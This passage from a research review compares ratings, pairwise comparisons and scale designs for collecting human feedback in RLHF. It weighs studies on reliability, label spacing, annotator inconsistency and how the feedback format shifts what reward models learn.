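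Comparisons produced better rankings partly because they supplied far more data. On each dimension, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others. To remove most of this advantage, Zhao and colleagues also converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs, so that each verdict came from either one comparison or two ratings. The experts still agreed more in their direct comparisons (chance-corrected agreement of 0.373) than in the converted ratings (0.306). However, the experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

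The 15 experts spent about 108 hours in total on comparisons and about 7 on ratings. A general form of the Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable the ratings would have been with more raters. If half a panel has reliability r, a group k times as large as that half has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Raising reliability from 0.757 to 0.836 requires a k of about 1.6, which means eight experts per category instead of five. Rating would then have taken about 11 hours. This estimate assumes that the additional experts would be much like the first five, and that their disagreements are random errors that average out.

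However, the experts may have compared more pairs than necessary. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model judge all 1,225 possible pairs in each category and found that rankings based on 612 of them correlated at 0.986 with rankings based on all of them. Accuracy had levelled off well before 612. Since these judgments came from a model, they don't establish how few human comparisons would be enough.

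### Why comparisons still need ratings

Although comparisons gave better rankings, Zhao and colleagues kept the ratings because comparisons can't show how good a painting is. The experts compared paintings only within a category, so the best landscape and the best figure painting each rank first in their category, even if one is a masterpiece and the other is mediocre. Allowing ties doesn't solve this, because an expert may call two excellent paintings or two bad ones a tie.

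Their solution uses the comparisons to determine most of the order of the paintings, and a few ratings as anchors to set what a 2 or a 4 means. For each category and dimension, they chose three to six anchor paintings that the experts had rated around 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement. They then used Elo, a chess rating system that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each game, to calculate scores from the comparisons. After each pass through the comparisons, the program moved the anchor paintings' scores part of the way back towards their rated levels. Finally, they used an S-shaped curve to convert all the scores to a range of 1 to 5.

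To check the result, Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.157 points on average with anchors and 0.282 without them. This agreement shows that the choice of algorithm matters little, but it doesn't show that the anchors are right, because both calculations used the same ones. If the experts rated the anchor paintings too high, every score would be too high.

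### What each format costs

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. The table shows how many judgements one rater needs to cover a set of items once. The best-worst column assumes twice as many sets of four as there are items, as in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment.

| Items | Ratings | All pairs | Best-worst sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 20 |
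| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 200 |

This growth is a serious problem when one ranking has to cover many items, such as a collection of paintings. It matters less for RLHF, where raters usually compare a few answers to the same prompt (four answers make six pairs).

A single comparison often takes less time than a rating. In seven crowdsourcing tasks reported in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), workers who compared items took 44% to 73% as long as workers who gave numeric scores. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested both formats on computer-generated gestures, and people finished pages with a pairwise choice about 6 seconds faster than pages with rating scales. The difference was less consistent among the painting experts, whose median times were 21 to 28 seconds per pair and 12 to 46 seconds per rated painting.

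Shah and colleagues prove that doubling the number of judgements roughly halves the squared error of the estimated qualities, whether judges score items from 0 to 100 or choose between two items. The extra information that scores appear to contain therefore doesn't give them a growing advantage, and which format is better depends on how noisy each judgement is. The proof assumes that the chosen pairs link all the items, directly or through others, and that no item is so much better than another that it practically always wins. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, measured the noise in a variety of tasks and found that it was often significantly higher in numeric scores.

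In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (Checco and Demartini, 2016), 600 crowdworkers judged ten popular paintings with one to five stars, by magnitude estimation, and by comparing all 45 pairs. They then saw the three resulting rankings without labels and chose the one that best matched their taste. Excluding ties, 243 chose the ranking from pairs, 107 the one from stars, and 98 the one from magnitude estimation. Magnitude estimation took the most time per question, but comparing all the pairs took the longest overall. Many workers complained that magnitude estimation required them to remember all their previous numbers.

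Checco and Demartini had workers vote on rankings of ten paintings produced by different methods. The pairwise ranking got the most votes in all six orders in which the methods were tested, although workers tended to prefer the ranking from whichever method they had used last. The comparison favoured the pairwise ranking because it used 45 answers instead of 10, and because five star levels can't put ten paintings in a full order.

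Researchers also have to decide whether to allow ties. Checco and Demartini didn't allow them, so a worker who liked two paintings equally had to pick one at random. Zhao and colleagues let their experts declare ties, and the experts did so for between 0% and 25.7% of pairs. Experts who used ties more often agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that some of them chose "tie" to avoid difficult decisions. Forcing them to choose would have produced a preference for those pairs, but that preference could have been nearly random.

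### Combining ratings and comparisons

Ratings can separate good items from bad ones with little effort, and comparisons can then put the good ones in order. Two papers from 2026 develop this idea mathematically, but both test it on simulated raters, which are programs that give random answers according to a formula.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. A thumbs-up counts as a win for the answer over that item. A single model similar to Bradley-Terry can then use both ratings and comparisons to estimate the quality of every item and the level of the neutral one. The model can also represent both answers in a pair as bad, because both can fall below neutral.

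In the first simulations by Fageot and colleagues, comparisons alone did slightly better than any mixture of comparisons and ratings. A comparison used as much of the budget as a rating, and errors on all items counted equally. In later simulations, a few items were far better than the rest, errors on the best items counted most, and the program used early ratings to choose which items to compare. Mixtures did best under these conditions, even though a comparison now used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. In the most striking case, the correlation with true quality, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with mixtures that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget. That budget was enough for 1,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of every item, far more than most developers could collect.

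Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, studied smaller budgets, equivalent to four ratings per item. Their algorithm searched for the best few of 10 to 160 items and chose each judgement based on the answers so far. They assumed that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is correct 75% of the time and a comparison of two random items is correct 85% of the time. The algorithm mostly used the first half of the budget for ratings, then switched to comparing items near the cutoff.

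Adding ratings to comparisons helped little when one comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings, but it helped more when one comparison used as much as three. With that increase, the loss from picking the wrong items grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with both formats. Ratings alone did worse than the mixture in both conditions. A simpler rule that split the budget evenly between ratings and comparisons came close to the full algorithm in some cases and was up to 29% worse in others.

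Both papers assume that comparisons cost more than ratings, but Shah and colleagues found that comparisons took less time. For long answers, a comparison could plausibly cost as much as two ratings, because a rater has to read two answers instead of one. A cost of eight ratings is hard to reconcile with the measured times. Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm also needs the raters' accuracy as an input. When the simulated raters were more accurate than the input value, the loss was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160 than when the algorithm was given the true accuracy.

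Simulated raters also don't get tired, and their neutral point stays fixed as they see better answers. In Parducci's experiments, people's ratings shifted with the other items in the batch. A similar shift while collecting feedback would make the early ratings misleading. Neither paper tests whether people who alternate between rating and comparing stay consistent in both.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

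Developers can also save effort by choosing pairs more carefully. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also used simulated raters to compare ways of choosing pairs from 100 items. They consider random pairs the standard approach in RLHF. The alternatives included comparing all 4,950 pairs and running a Swiss tournament, which pairs items with similar scores in each round.

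Their best method was a Swiss tournament that picks pairs by how much the answer is expected to reveal. If p is the estimated probability that the first item wins, the value of the comparison is approximately

p × (1 − p)

An even match has a value of 0.25, while a match with a 90% favourite has a value of only 0.09, since the rater will probably confirm what the scores already imply. The tournament needed up to 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to recover the true values better than the tournament did. However, developers must process each round of the tournament's answers before they can choose the next pairs, whereas they can prepare random pairs in advance.

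The simulated raters make random errors on close matches, and these errors cancel out over many comparisons. Real raters may choose between two nearly equal answers based on something irrelevant that they all notice, as Langsford and colleagues' participants did when they preferred "leaves green" to "leaves burnt". A method that seeks out close matches would then collect more of these shared errors than random pairing would. The tournament also depends on being able to compare any item with any other, but in RLHF raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. With four answers per prompt, a tournament has few pairs to choose from.

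## Reliability studies of scale points, sliders and category labels

Developers who want to know whether an item is good in absolute terms still need ratings, so they must choose the number of scale points. Extra points help only if raters can perceive smaller differences and report them consistently. Psychologists have disagreed for a century about the best number. Early studies found that reliability levelled off at about seven points, but one from 1939 found gains up to 12 points and smaller gains up to 30. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a paper on AI raters, still describes the findings on human raters as inconclusive.

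### Finer scales in questionnaires

Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) gave 3,434 Taiwanese pupils a career-interest test for their paper *How continuous is continuous enough?*. The test had ten questions for each of six types of interest. They compared ten response formats, from a five-point scale to a slider. Each pupil answered the same questions in two or three formats, and groups with neighbouring formats had one format in common so the researchers could link the results. Reliability here is the share of the variation in pupils' estimated interest that isn't measurement error. The table shows it for the least and most reliable types of interest.

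| Format | Realistic (practical work) | Conventional (orderly office work) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.626 | 0.803 |
| 7 points | 0.729 | 0.853 |
| 9 points | 0.765 | 0.870 |
| 20 points | 0.800 | 0.860 |
| 101 points | 0.835 | 0.887 |
| Slider | 0.841 | 0.902 |

Yang and colleagues estimate that gains in reliability slow at about 7.6 points. Reliability mostly fluctuated between 9 and 20 points and was highest for the 101-point scale and the slider. The higher reliability of these two formats is hard to interpret because the researchers assigned whole classes to formats, and only one of the eight groups used the slider, so differences between classes may have contributed.

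They also ran a simulation, which suggests that fine scales matter most when there are few answers to combine. With 200 simulated people and an 11-question test, reliability rose from 0.81 on a three-point scale to 0.86 on a continuous one. With 61 questions, it rose only from 0.97 to 0.98. The simulation couldn't have shown any harm from extra points, because it produced the coarse answers by rounding continuous ones, so a finer scale always kept more information.

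In *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, Haslbeck, Jover Martínez and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students to a seven-point scale or a slider from 0 to 100. They prompted the students six times a day for 14 days to rate 14 feelings, such as happiness and loneliness. The analysis covers 63 students who used the seven-point scale and 56 who used the slider.

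With both scales converted to a range of 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.26 on the slider and 0.20 on the seven-point scale. Successive reports of the same feeling correlated at 0.26 on the slider and 0.20 on the seven-point scale. The largest difference was in validity. Students' average ratings correlated more strongly with questionnaires about psychological symptoms they had filled in beforehand, by 44% for anxiety and 147% for stress. The scales did not differ reliably in missing reports or in the time a survey took, which was 135 seconds with the seven-point scale and 137 with the slider.

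The slider did better than the seven-point scale in both studies, though Yang and colleagues measured only reliability, and Haslbeck and colleagues' strongest result concerns validity. The finer scale may not have caused that result. Rounding the slider answers to seven points accounted for 28% of the difference in average ratings but none of the difference in correlations with the symptom questionnaires. If the extra detail had produced the stronger correlations, rounding should have weakened them. The two formats also looked different on the screen, and correlations across about 60 people per group are imprecise. Haslbeck and colleagues were surprised by the size of the effect and call for a replication.

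### From moods to texts

A questionnaire measures differences between people, whereas a developer wants to measure differences between answers. Someone who marks everything high on a questionnaire looks consistently different from other people, which increases the measured reliability. When the same person rates chatbot answers, this habit is an error that raises the scores of whichever answers they rate. A slider may give people more room to differ in this way, so some of its advantage in questionnaires could be useless or harmful in annotation.

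Questionnaires are better evidence about how people use a scale. The slider group in the mood study had 28% fewer averages of exactly zero, which suggests that some people who chose the bottom category felt slightly more than nothing. Raters who judge mostly good answers could have the same difficulty showing small differences at the top of a seven-point scale.

Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, asked crowdworkers to judge how positive or negative the writers of 100 product reviews felt. Each review received ten ratings in each of three formats: seven labelled categories, a slider with a handle to move, and a blank line to click on. The intraclass correlation in the table is the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between the reviews.

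| Format | Intraclass correlation | Correlation with the reviews' true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Slider with a handle | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.877 |

Seven categories were thus as reliable as the slider, and the blank line was less reliable even though it recorded differences as fine as the slider's. When ten ratings were averaged, reliability was 0.96 for the seven categories and the slider and 0.94 for the blank line, so the choice of format hardly matters with that many raters.

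Older annotation projects also found little benefit from fine scales. *GENIE* (2021) compared two and five categories for rating machine-written answers and found little difference, although averages of five-category ratings were slightly more stable from day to day. *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) switched from a ten-point scale to a five-point one after annotators found ten points too detailed for rating generated images. The 100-level scale in Roitero's search experiments is an exception.

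### Rounding error and a rater's own variability

If raters' impressions are spread evenly within each step of a scale, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of the step's width divided by √12. Raters would also give somewhat different answers if asked again. When these two errors are independent, they combine as

total error = √(own variability² + width²/12)

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, give a realistic figure for how much a rater's answers vary. They had 39 Thai crowdworkers answer questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. When a question was repeated, the answer moved by 1.54 points on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.36, or 1.33 without the effect of rounding to whole points. The table shows what would happen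 if the same people used scales with a different number of points over the same range.

| Points | Width of a step | Rounding error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.67 | 1.06 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 0.64 | 1.48 |
| 7 | 1.57 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| 101 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

Going from three points to seven reduces the total error by 17%, and going from seven to 101 reduces it by only another 5%. The table's figures are for raters who are equally consistent on every scale. If using 101 points made raters' own variability 6% larger, for example because they hesitated between 71 and 74, the advantage over seven points would disappear. An 11% increase would cancel the advantage over five points. Raters might also round to multiples of five or ten, leaving many of the extra points unused.

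The best number of points also depends on the rater. The most consistent crowdworker's answers changed by 0.45 points on average, and the least consistent one's by 4.18. A five-point scale would discard real information from the first worker's answers but very little from the second's.

How much reliability is lost by rounding depends on where the boundaries between categories fall, as well as on the number of points. In *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)*, Sung and Wu (2018) moved these boundaries in simulations and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability based on how closely the answers to related questions agree. For one simulated trait, alpha was 0.71 on a continuous scale. Depending on the boundaries, it was 0.65 or 0.69 with five categories and 0.48 or 0.64 with three. The five-category scale that scored 0.65 barely improved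 on the three-category scale that scored 0.64 because its two outer categories were so extreme that few answers fell into them. A developer will likewise gain little by adding a category that raters seldom use.

Sung and Wu also designed a slider that lets people place several items on one line and move them until their positions look right. A rater using it for four chatbot answers would record their order, the distances between them and whether each is good or bad overall. However, Sung and Wu acknowledge that items on the same line affect each other's positions, much as items in a batch do in range-frequency theory.

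### Uneven spacing between labels

Many category scales give each point a verbal label, which developers then code as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In *Interpretation of response categories in patient-reported rating scales*, Knutsson, Rydström and colleagues (2010) tested whether such labels are evenly spaced. They asked 51 people with Parkinson's disease and 36 people of similar age without it to mark where 21 Swedish labels fell on 100-millimetre lines. Each label appeared on its own sheet, in random order. For frequency labels, the line ran from "never" to "always". The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

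The table shows the labels from a common questionnaire for Parkinson's disease. The fourth column gives the average positions converted to a scale from 1 to 5.

| Label | Usual code | Average position (mm) | Position as a code | Lowest and highest position (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 (fixed) | 1.00 | |
| Occasionally | 2 | 30.8 | 2.23 | 4 to 82 |
| Sometimes | 3 | 45.9 | 2.84 | 14 to 91 |
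| Often | 4 | 74.7 | 3.99 | 32 to 98 |
| Always | 5 | 100 (fixed) | 5.00 | |

The step from "sometimes" to "often" is almost twice as large as the step from "occasionally" to "sometimes", though the usual coding counts each as one point. Intensity labels were also unevenly spaced. "Moderately" was at 42.1, "quite a bit" at 73.5 and "a lot" at 73.7. Knutsson and colleagues looked for evenly spaced sets of three, four, five and six labels and found none.

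Spacing this uneven can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose five raters say how often each of two chatbots gives a helpful answer. All five choose "sometimes" for the first chatbot. For the second, three choose "occasionally" and two choose "often". The first chatbot has the higher average with the usual codes (3.0 to 2.8), but the second has the higher average with the labels' average positions on the line (48.4 to 45.9).

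Replacing the codes with these average positions would correct the spacing for the group but not for individuals, since one person placed "sometimes" at 14 and another at 91. People also placed the labels without context, and they may understand "often" differently when it refers to headaches than to factual errors. Numbers without verbal labels can have a similar problem. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* describes an experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when its points ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10.

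*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes a method that uses raters' written explanations of their choices to convert four categories into scores from 0 to 100. Two answers with the same label can then get different scores. The conversion didn't reduce the correlation between raters, but this doesn't establish that the distances between the new scores are right.

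### Combining fine-grained ratings

Once several people have rated an item, a developer usually averages their ratings. Kagrecha and colleagues investigated when this wastes information. They randomly divided their 39 crowdworkers into a group of 20 and a group of 19, then used ratings from members of the first group to predict how the second group's answers were distributed. They compared two methods:

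- *Regularised averaging* takes the share of raters who gave each score and pulls it towards the typical distribution for all questions.
- *Supervised learning* trains a small neural network on questions that both groups have answered. The network receives each rater's exact score and learns how that rater's scores relate to the second group's answers.

Averaging predicts what share of people will give an item a score of 0 or below using only whether each rater's score was 0 or below. Suppose two raters both give −1, but one usually gives −4 and the other usually gives +3. The first rater's −1 suggests that other people will like the item, and the second's suggests that they won't. Averaging treats the two scores alike, whereas the network can learn the difference. When raters have only two possible answers, averaging doesn't discard an exact score, so the network has little advantage.

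| Scale | Reduction in raters needed to match averaging | Raters needed to match an average of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Very small | About 17 |
| 5 points | 44% | About 10 |
| 11 points | 54% | About 8 |

The reduction was smaller when Kagrecha and colleagues predicted the share of people on each side of neutral, which is closer to what a reward model learns. The network then needed 29% fewer raters with five points and 36% fewer with 11. These percentages compare two ways of using the same ratings, so they don't show how much better an 11-point scale is than a five-point one. Kagrecha and colleagues created the two- and five-point answers by grouping the 11-point ones, so the experiment can't show whether people are more consistent when they use a shorter scale.

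The network needs extra ratings for training, so it reduces the total number of ratings only in large projects. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 items and 20 five-point ratings of each, or 200,000 ratings. With the 29% reduction, the network needs 14 ratings per item, plus ratings from 20 additional people on 1,000 training items. The total is 160,000, which is 20% fewer than with averaging. On the same assumptions, a project with fewer than about 3,300 items would need more ratings with the network than without it.

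The benefit also depends on the number of raters per item. A 44% reduction saves eight people out of 18, but would save only about one out of three if the same percentage held. The experiment covered panels of two to 18 people, all of whom rated every item. Kagrecha and colleagues leave to future work the case where each item has only one judgement and different people judge different items, so that a network has to learn each rater's habits from a scattered set of items.

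## Studies of how the format changes what annotators prefer

Two formats can each be reliable and still favour different answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers and reported that the two formats disagreed in about 60% of cases. Ties and ordinary disagreement between people account for much of that figure.

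### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal and colleagues randomly selected 500 pairs of answers to the same instruction, all generated by Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rated the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others chose the better answer in each pair or marked the two as equal, an option they were told to use sparingly. Four workers judged each answer or pair, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three of them.

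To compare the formats, the researchers treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one. The table shows the results for the 500 pairs as percentages.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first answer higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second answer higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

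The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. In another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs, but that is 34% of the pairs in which both produced a winner (41.5% of the total).

Some of the ties may come from rounding. In a related analysis, Bansal and colleagues rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would both become 6 and count as a tie. A developer who trained on the unrounded averages would keep that difference.

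### How much disagreement would noise produce?

Two groups of people who use the same format will also disagree on some pairs. When Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, agreement was 62.7%. The gap between this figure and the 40.6% agreement between formats can't be attributed to the format, because the two were scored differently. When one side chose a tie and the other chose a winner, the pair earned half a point in the 62.7% figure but nothing in the 40.6% figure. With half a point for each such pair, agreement between the formats rises to 63.1%, almost the same as agreement within the pairwise format.

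This comparison still makes the formats look slightly more consistent with each other than they are. The 63.1% is the agreement between two panels of three people, while the 62.7% is the agreement between one person and a panel. Panels' judgments vary less than individuals' do, so two panels that both made comparisons should agree more than 62.7% of the time.

A simple model can estimate how much disagreement to expect if the format has no effect. Suppose there are no ties and each worker, in either format, favours the generally preferred answer 70% of the time. A majority of three workers then favours it 78% of the time. One worker agrees with the majority of three others 61% of the time, and two panels of three pick opposite winners 34% of the time. The last two figures are close to what Bansal and colleagues observed. Real pairs vary in difficulty and ratings are not votes, so the model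 doesn't rule out a format effect, but noise alone could produce most of the reversals.

The reversals also tended to involve answers of similar quality. The average difference in rating was 1.58 points when the formats picked the same winner and 1.28 when they picked opposite winners. Disagreement among raters can produce gaps of this size. One worker's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points on average. If these deviations are independent and roughly normal, the gap between the average ratings of two equally good answers, each rated by three people, has a standard deviation of nearly one point. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that AI judges, too, are inconsistent mainly on close pairs, although every model tested was also inconsistent on some pairs that people rank far apart.

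Collecting each format twice from different people, as Langsford and colleagues did with sentences, would separate noise from the effect of format. Bansal and colleagues instead added a third format, in which people saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The resulting preferences disagreed with those from the separate ratings in 58% of cases, about the same rate as when people picked a winner. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. But the two rates would also be similar if any second round of judgements disagreed with the first about this often.

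They also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its judgments in the two formats disagreed for 58% of the pairs, which differences between people can't explain. The researchers recorded a tie whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers, and 47% of its comparisons ended as ties. Much of the disagreement between formats may therefore come from this inconsistency. In a smaller test of GPT-4, a stronger model, the two formats disagreed in 50% of cases.

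### What raters give as their reasons

If ratings and comparisons differed only because of noise, people's reasons would not differ systematically between the two formats. To check this, Bansal and colleagues asked separate groups to explain their judgements of answers to 50 instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people peeling something. One answer was short and followed some of the rules, and the other was a long story that broke most of them. Three raters gave the short answer 4, 4 and 5 and the long one 2, 1 and 2, mostly citing the broken rules. In the comparison, two of three people preferred the long answer, and one of those two found the short one boring.

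The format seems to have a real effect on what annotators prefer, since people who rated the answers checked them against the instructions, while people who compared them looked for contrasts. But the paper's abstract says the opposite, that raters favour dense answers and people making comparisons favour accuracy. The examples don't show a consistent direction for the effect. Length doesn't show one either, because the preferred and rejected answers in human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length. In another example, the two answers got average ratings of 6 and 7, and people preferred the lower-rated one by two to one, which could easily happen by chance.

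### Models trained on each format

The strongest evidence for a format effect comes from tests run after training. Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgements to train on, so they used about 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5. They trained one reward model on the ratings with squared error and another on the comparisons, excluding ties, with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

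When people compared pairs, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The win rate rose to 39.2% when the reward model trained on ratings chose the answer, and to 45.1% when the one trained on comparisons did. When people instead rated each answer separately, the model trained on comparisons no longer did better. It improved on random choice by 4.3 points, while the model trained on ratings improved on it by 5.0.

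Bansal and colleagues repeated the test in several ways, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table shows the comparison-trained system's lead over the ratings-trained one, in percentage points. A negative number means the comparison-trained system was behind.

| Test | Lead when the judge compares | Lead when the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, human judges | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best-of-64 with a different reward model | +3.4 | −5.7 |
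| The same, with ratings converted to comparisons before training | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected answers | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, the system did better against its rival when the test used the same format as its training labels. Random label errors would make a reward model worse, but they wouldn't make the winner depend on the format of the test. In the third row, both reward models used the same loss, so the loss can't explain the difference between them.

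GPT-3.5 supplied the labels for all the tests and was also the judge in the last three, so a reward model could gain by learning GPT-3.5's quirks in one format. Human judges avoid this problem, but with 553 instructions each win rate has a standard error of about two points. The 5.9-point lead among human judges is therefore suggestive, and −0.7 is indistinguishable from zero. All the models are from 2023 or earlier. The result is still a warning about evaluation, because a developer would report a gain of 11 points after testing the comparison-trained system by comparison but only four after testing it by ratings.

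### Annotators who contradict themselves

The study with human workers couldn't show how often one person gives different answers to the same question, because different people used the two formats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such contradictions in two datasets of ratings on scales of about 100 points. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms ratings of how harmful a request is. Both analyses are relevant to how stable ratings are, though neither compares rating formats.

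In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with ratings at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning the person formed an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed important. For instance, a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, and one annotator rated it 87 and later 54.

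The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common such swings are. The paper's estimates vary widely. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM differ by 15 points or more, compared with 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. The classification was also a matter of judgement and didn't account for which other answers the annotator had seen at the time, although range-frequency theory predicts that these affect ratings.

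PluriHarms shows the difference between noise and bias more clearly. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. Although 22% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences nearly cancelled out. Another pair, which asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Adding annotators would not remove that gap. The gap is an error only if the two requests are equally dangerous, which the researchers judged by reading them.

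They then measured how much each annotator's harm ratings varied within a topic, relative to the same person's ratings of random requests. The abstract reports that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. In the detailed analysis, however, the 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, who rated requests as less harmful. If the halves rated equally many requests, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five annotators, described in an appendix, majority verdicts changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent annotators took part and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The paper doesn't explain how these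 counts relate to the 18.6% reversal rate.

Filtering annotators may change many verdicts without improving them. Requests on one topic can range from harmless to dangerous, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them will give varied ratings and may look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering or weighting annotators this way improves a reward model. They did find that the annotators with the most varied ratings tended to be more lenient, so unstable ratings don't necessarily average out.

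### Changing the question on purpose

Reward models are based on an assumed rule that links people's values to their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to use the interface to get people to follow this rule, instead of finding a rule that fits people better.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between short sections of two routes. One rule for choosing, partial return, favours the section that collects more points, while another, regret, favours the section with better decisions. Partial return may therefore favour a detour for a coin when regret favours a path towards the destination. Because the researchers had taught everyone the same scoring system, they knew which section someone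 applying either rule perfectly would choose.

They tested three interventions:

- *Displaying the quantity.* Participants saw each section's points or regret on the screen. This moved choices strongly towards the intended rule, with about 40 people per group, but it requires the developer to know the true reward already.
- *Training.* Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the quantities. Both groups followed their rule more closely in the same game. In a new game with different rewards, only training in partial return had a significant effect on choices.
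- *Rewording the question.* Nine people per group saw "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording moved choices significantly towards partial return. The third had a smaller effect on regret that wasn't significant.

In a version of the game with random events, neither reworded question significantly shifted choices in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted choices towards a rule it wasn't meant to promote.

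Getting people to follow the assumed rule also didn't always help the algorithm learn. With most interventions, the learned rewards produced near-optimal play more often, but choices from people trained in partial return led to worse results than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the reward being hard to recover from choices that follow partial return. They also note that the rules they tested differ mainly in tasks with many steps, and that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step. For chatbot feedback, the experiment is more relevant as evidence that wording can change choices than as a source of wording to copy.

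### Does the format reveal a preference or help to create it?

Annotators may already have an opinion of each answer, which each format records with some error, or they may form the opinion while responding, in which case a different format can lead to a different opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the second view to psychology research, including 1971 experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher number.

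If the formats disagree because of random error, their results should converge as more people judge each item, as happened with Kiritchenko and Mohammad's words and phrases. If the format changes opinions consistently, some disagreement should remain however many people take part. Langsford and colleagues' sentence about green leaves may be an example. Bansal and colleagues used four workers per item, which is too few for this test. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has both ratings and preferences for the same answers, so it allows another check of how well the formats match.

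Ties, close pairs and differences between people can account for most of the 59%, which fits the first reading. The best support for the second reading comes from the trained models, whose ranking depended on the format of the test, and from the reworded questions about routes. But even in the route questions, participants need not have invented a preference. They knew what every coin and move was worth, and the rewording may only have changed which part of that knowledge they used.

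The rating format can influence judgments of some chatbot answers more than others. A rater who knows the correct drug dose has a reason to prefer the answer that states it, whether the interface shows one answer or two. A rater deciding whether a neutral reply about a celebrity is balanced or evasive has no correct answer to check against, so seeing a blunter reply beside it could determine their judgment. For replies like this, adding raters would make the reward model better at predicting what people choose in the format used to collect the ratings, but not what they would choose in another.

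## Training experiments with ratings and graded comparisons

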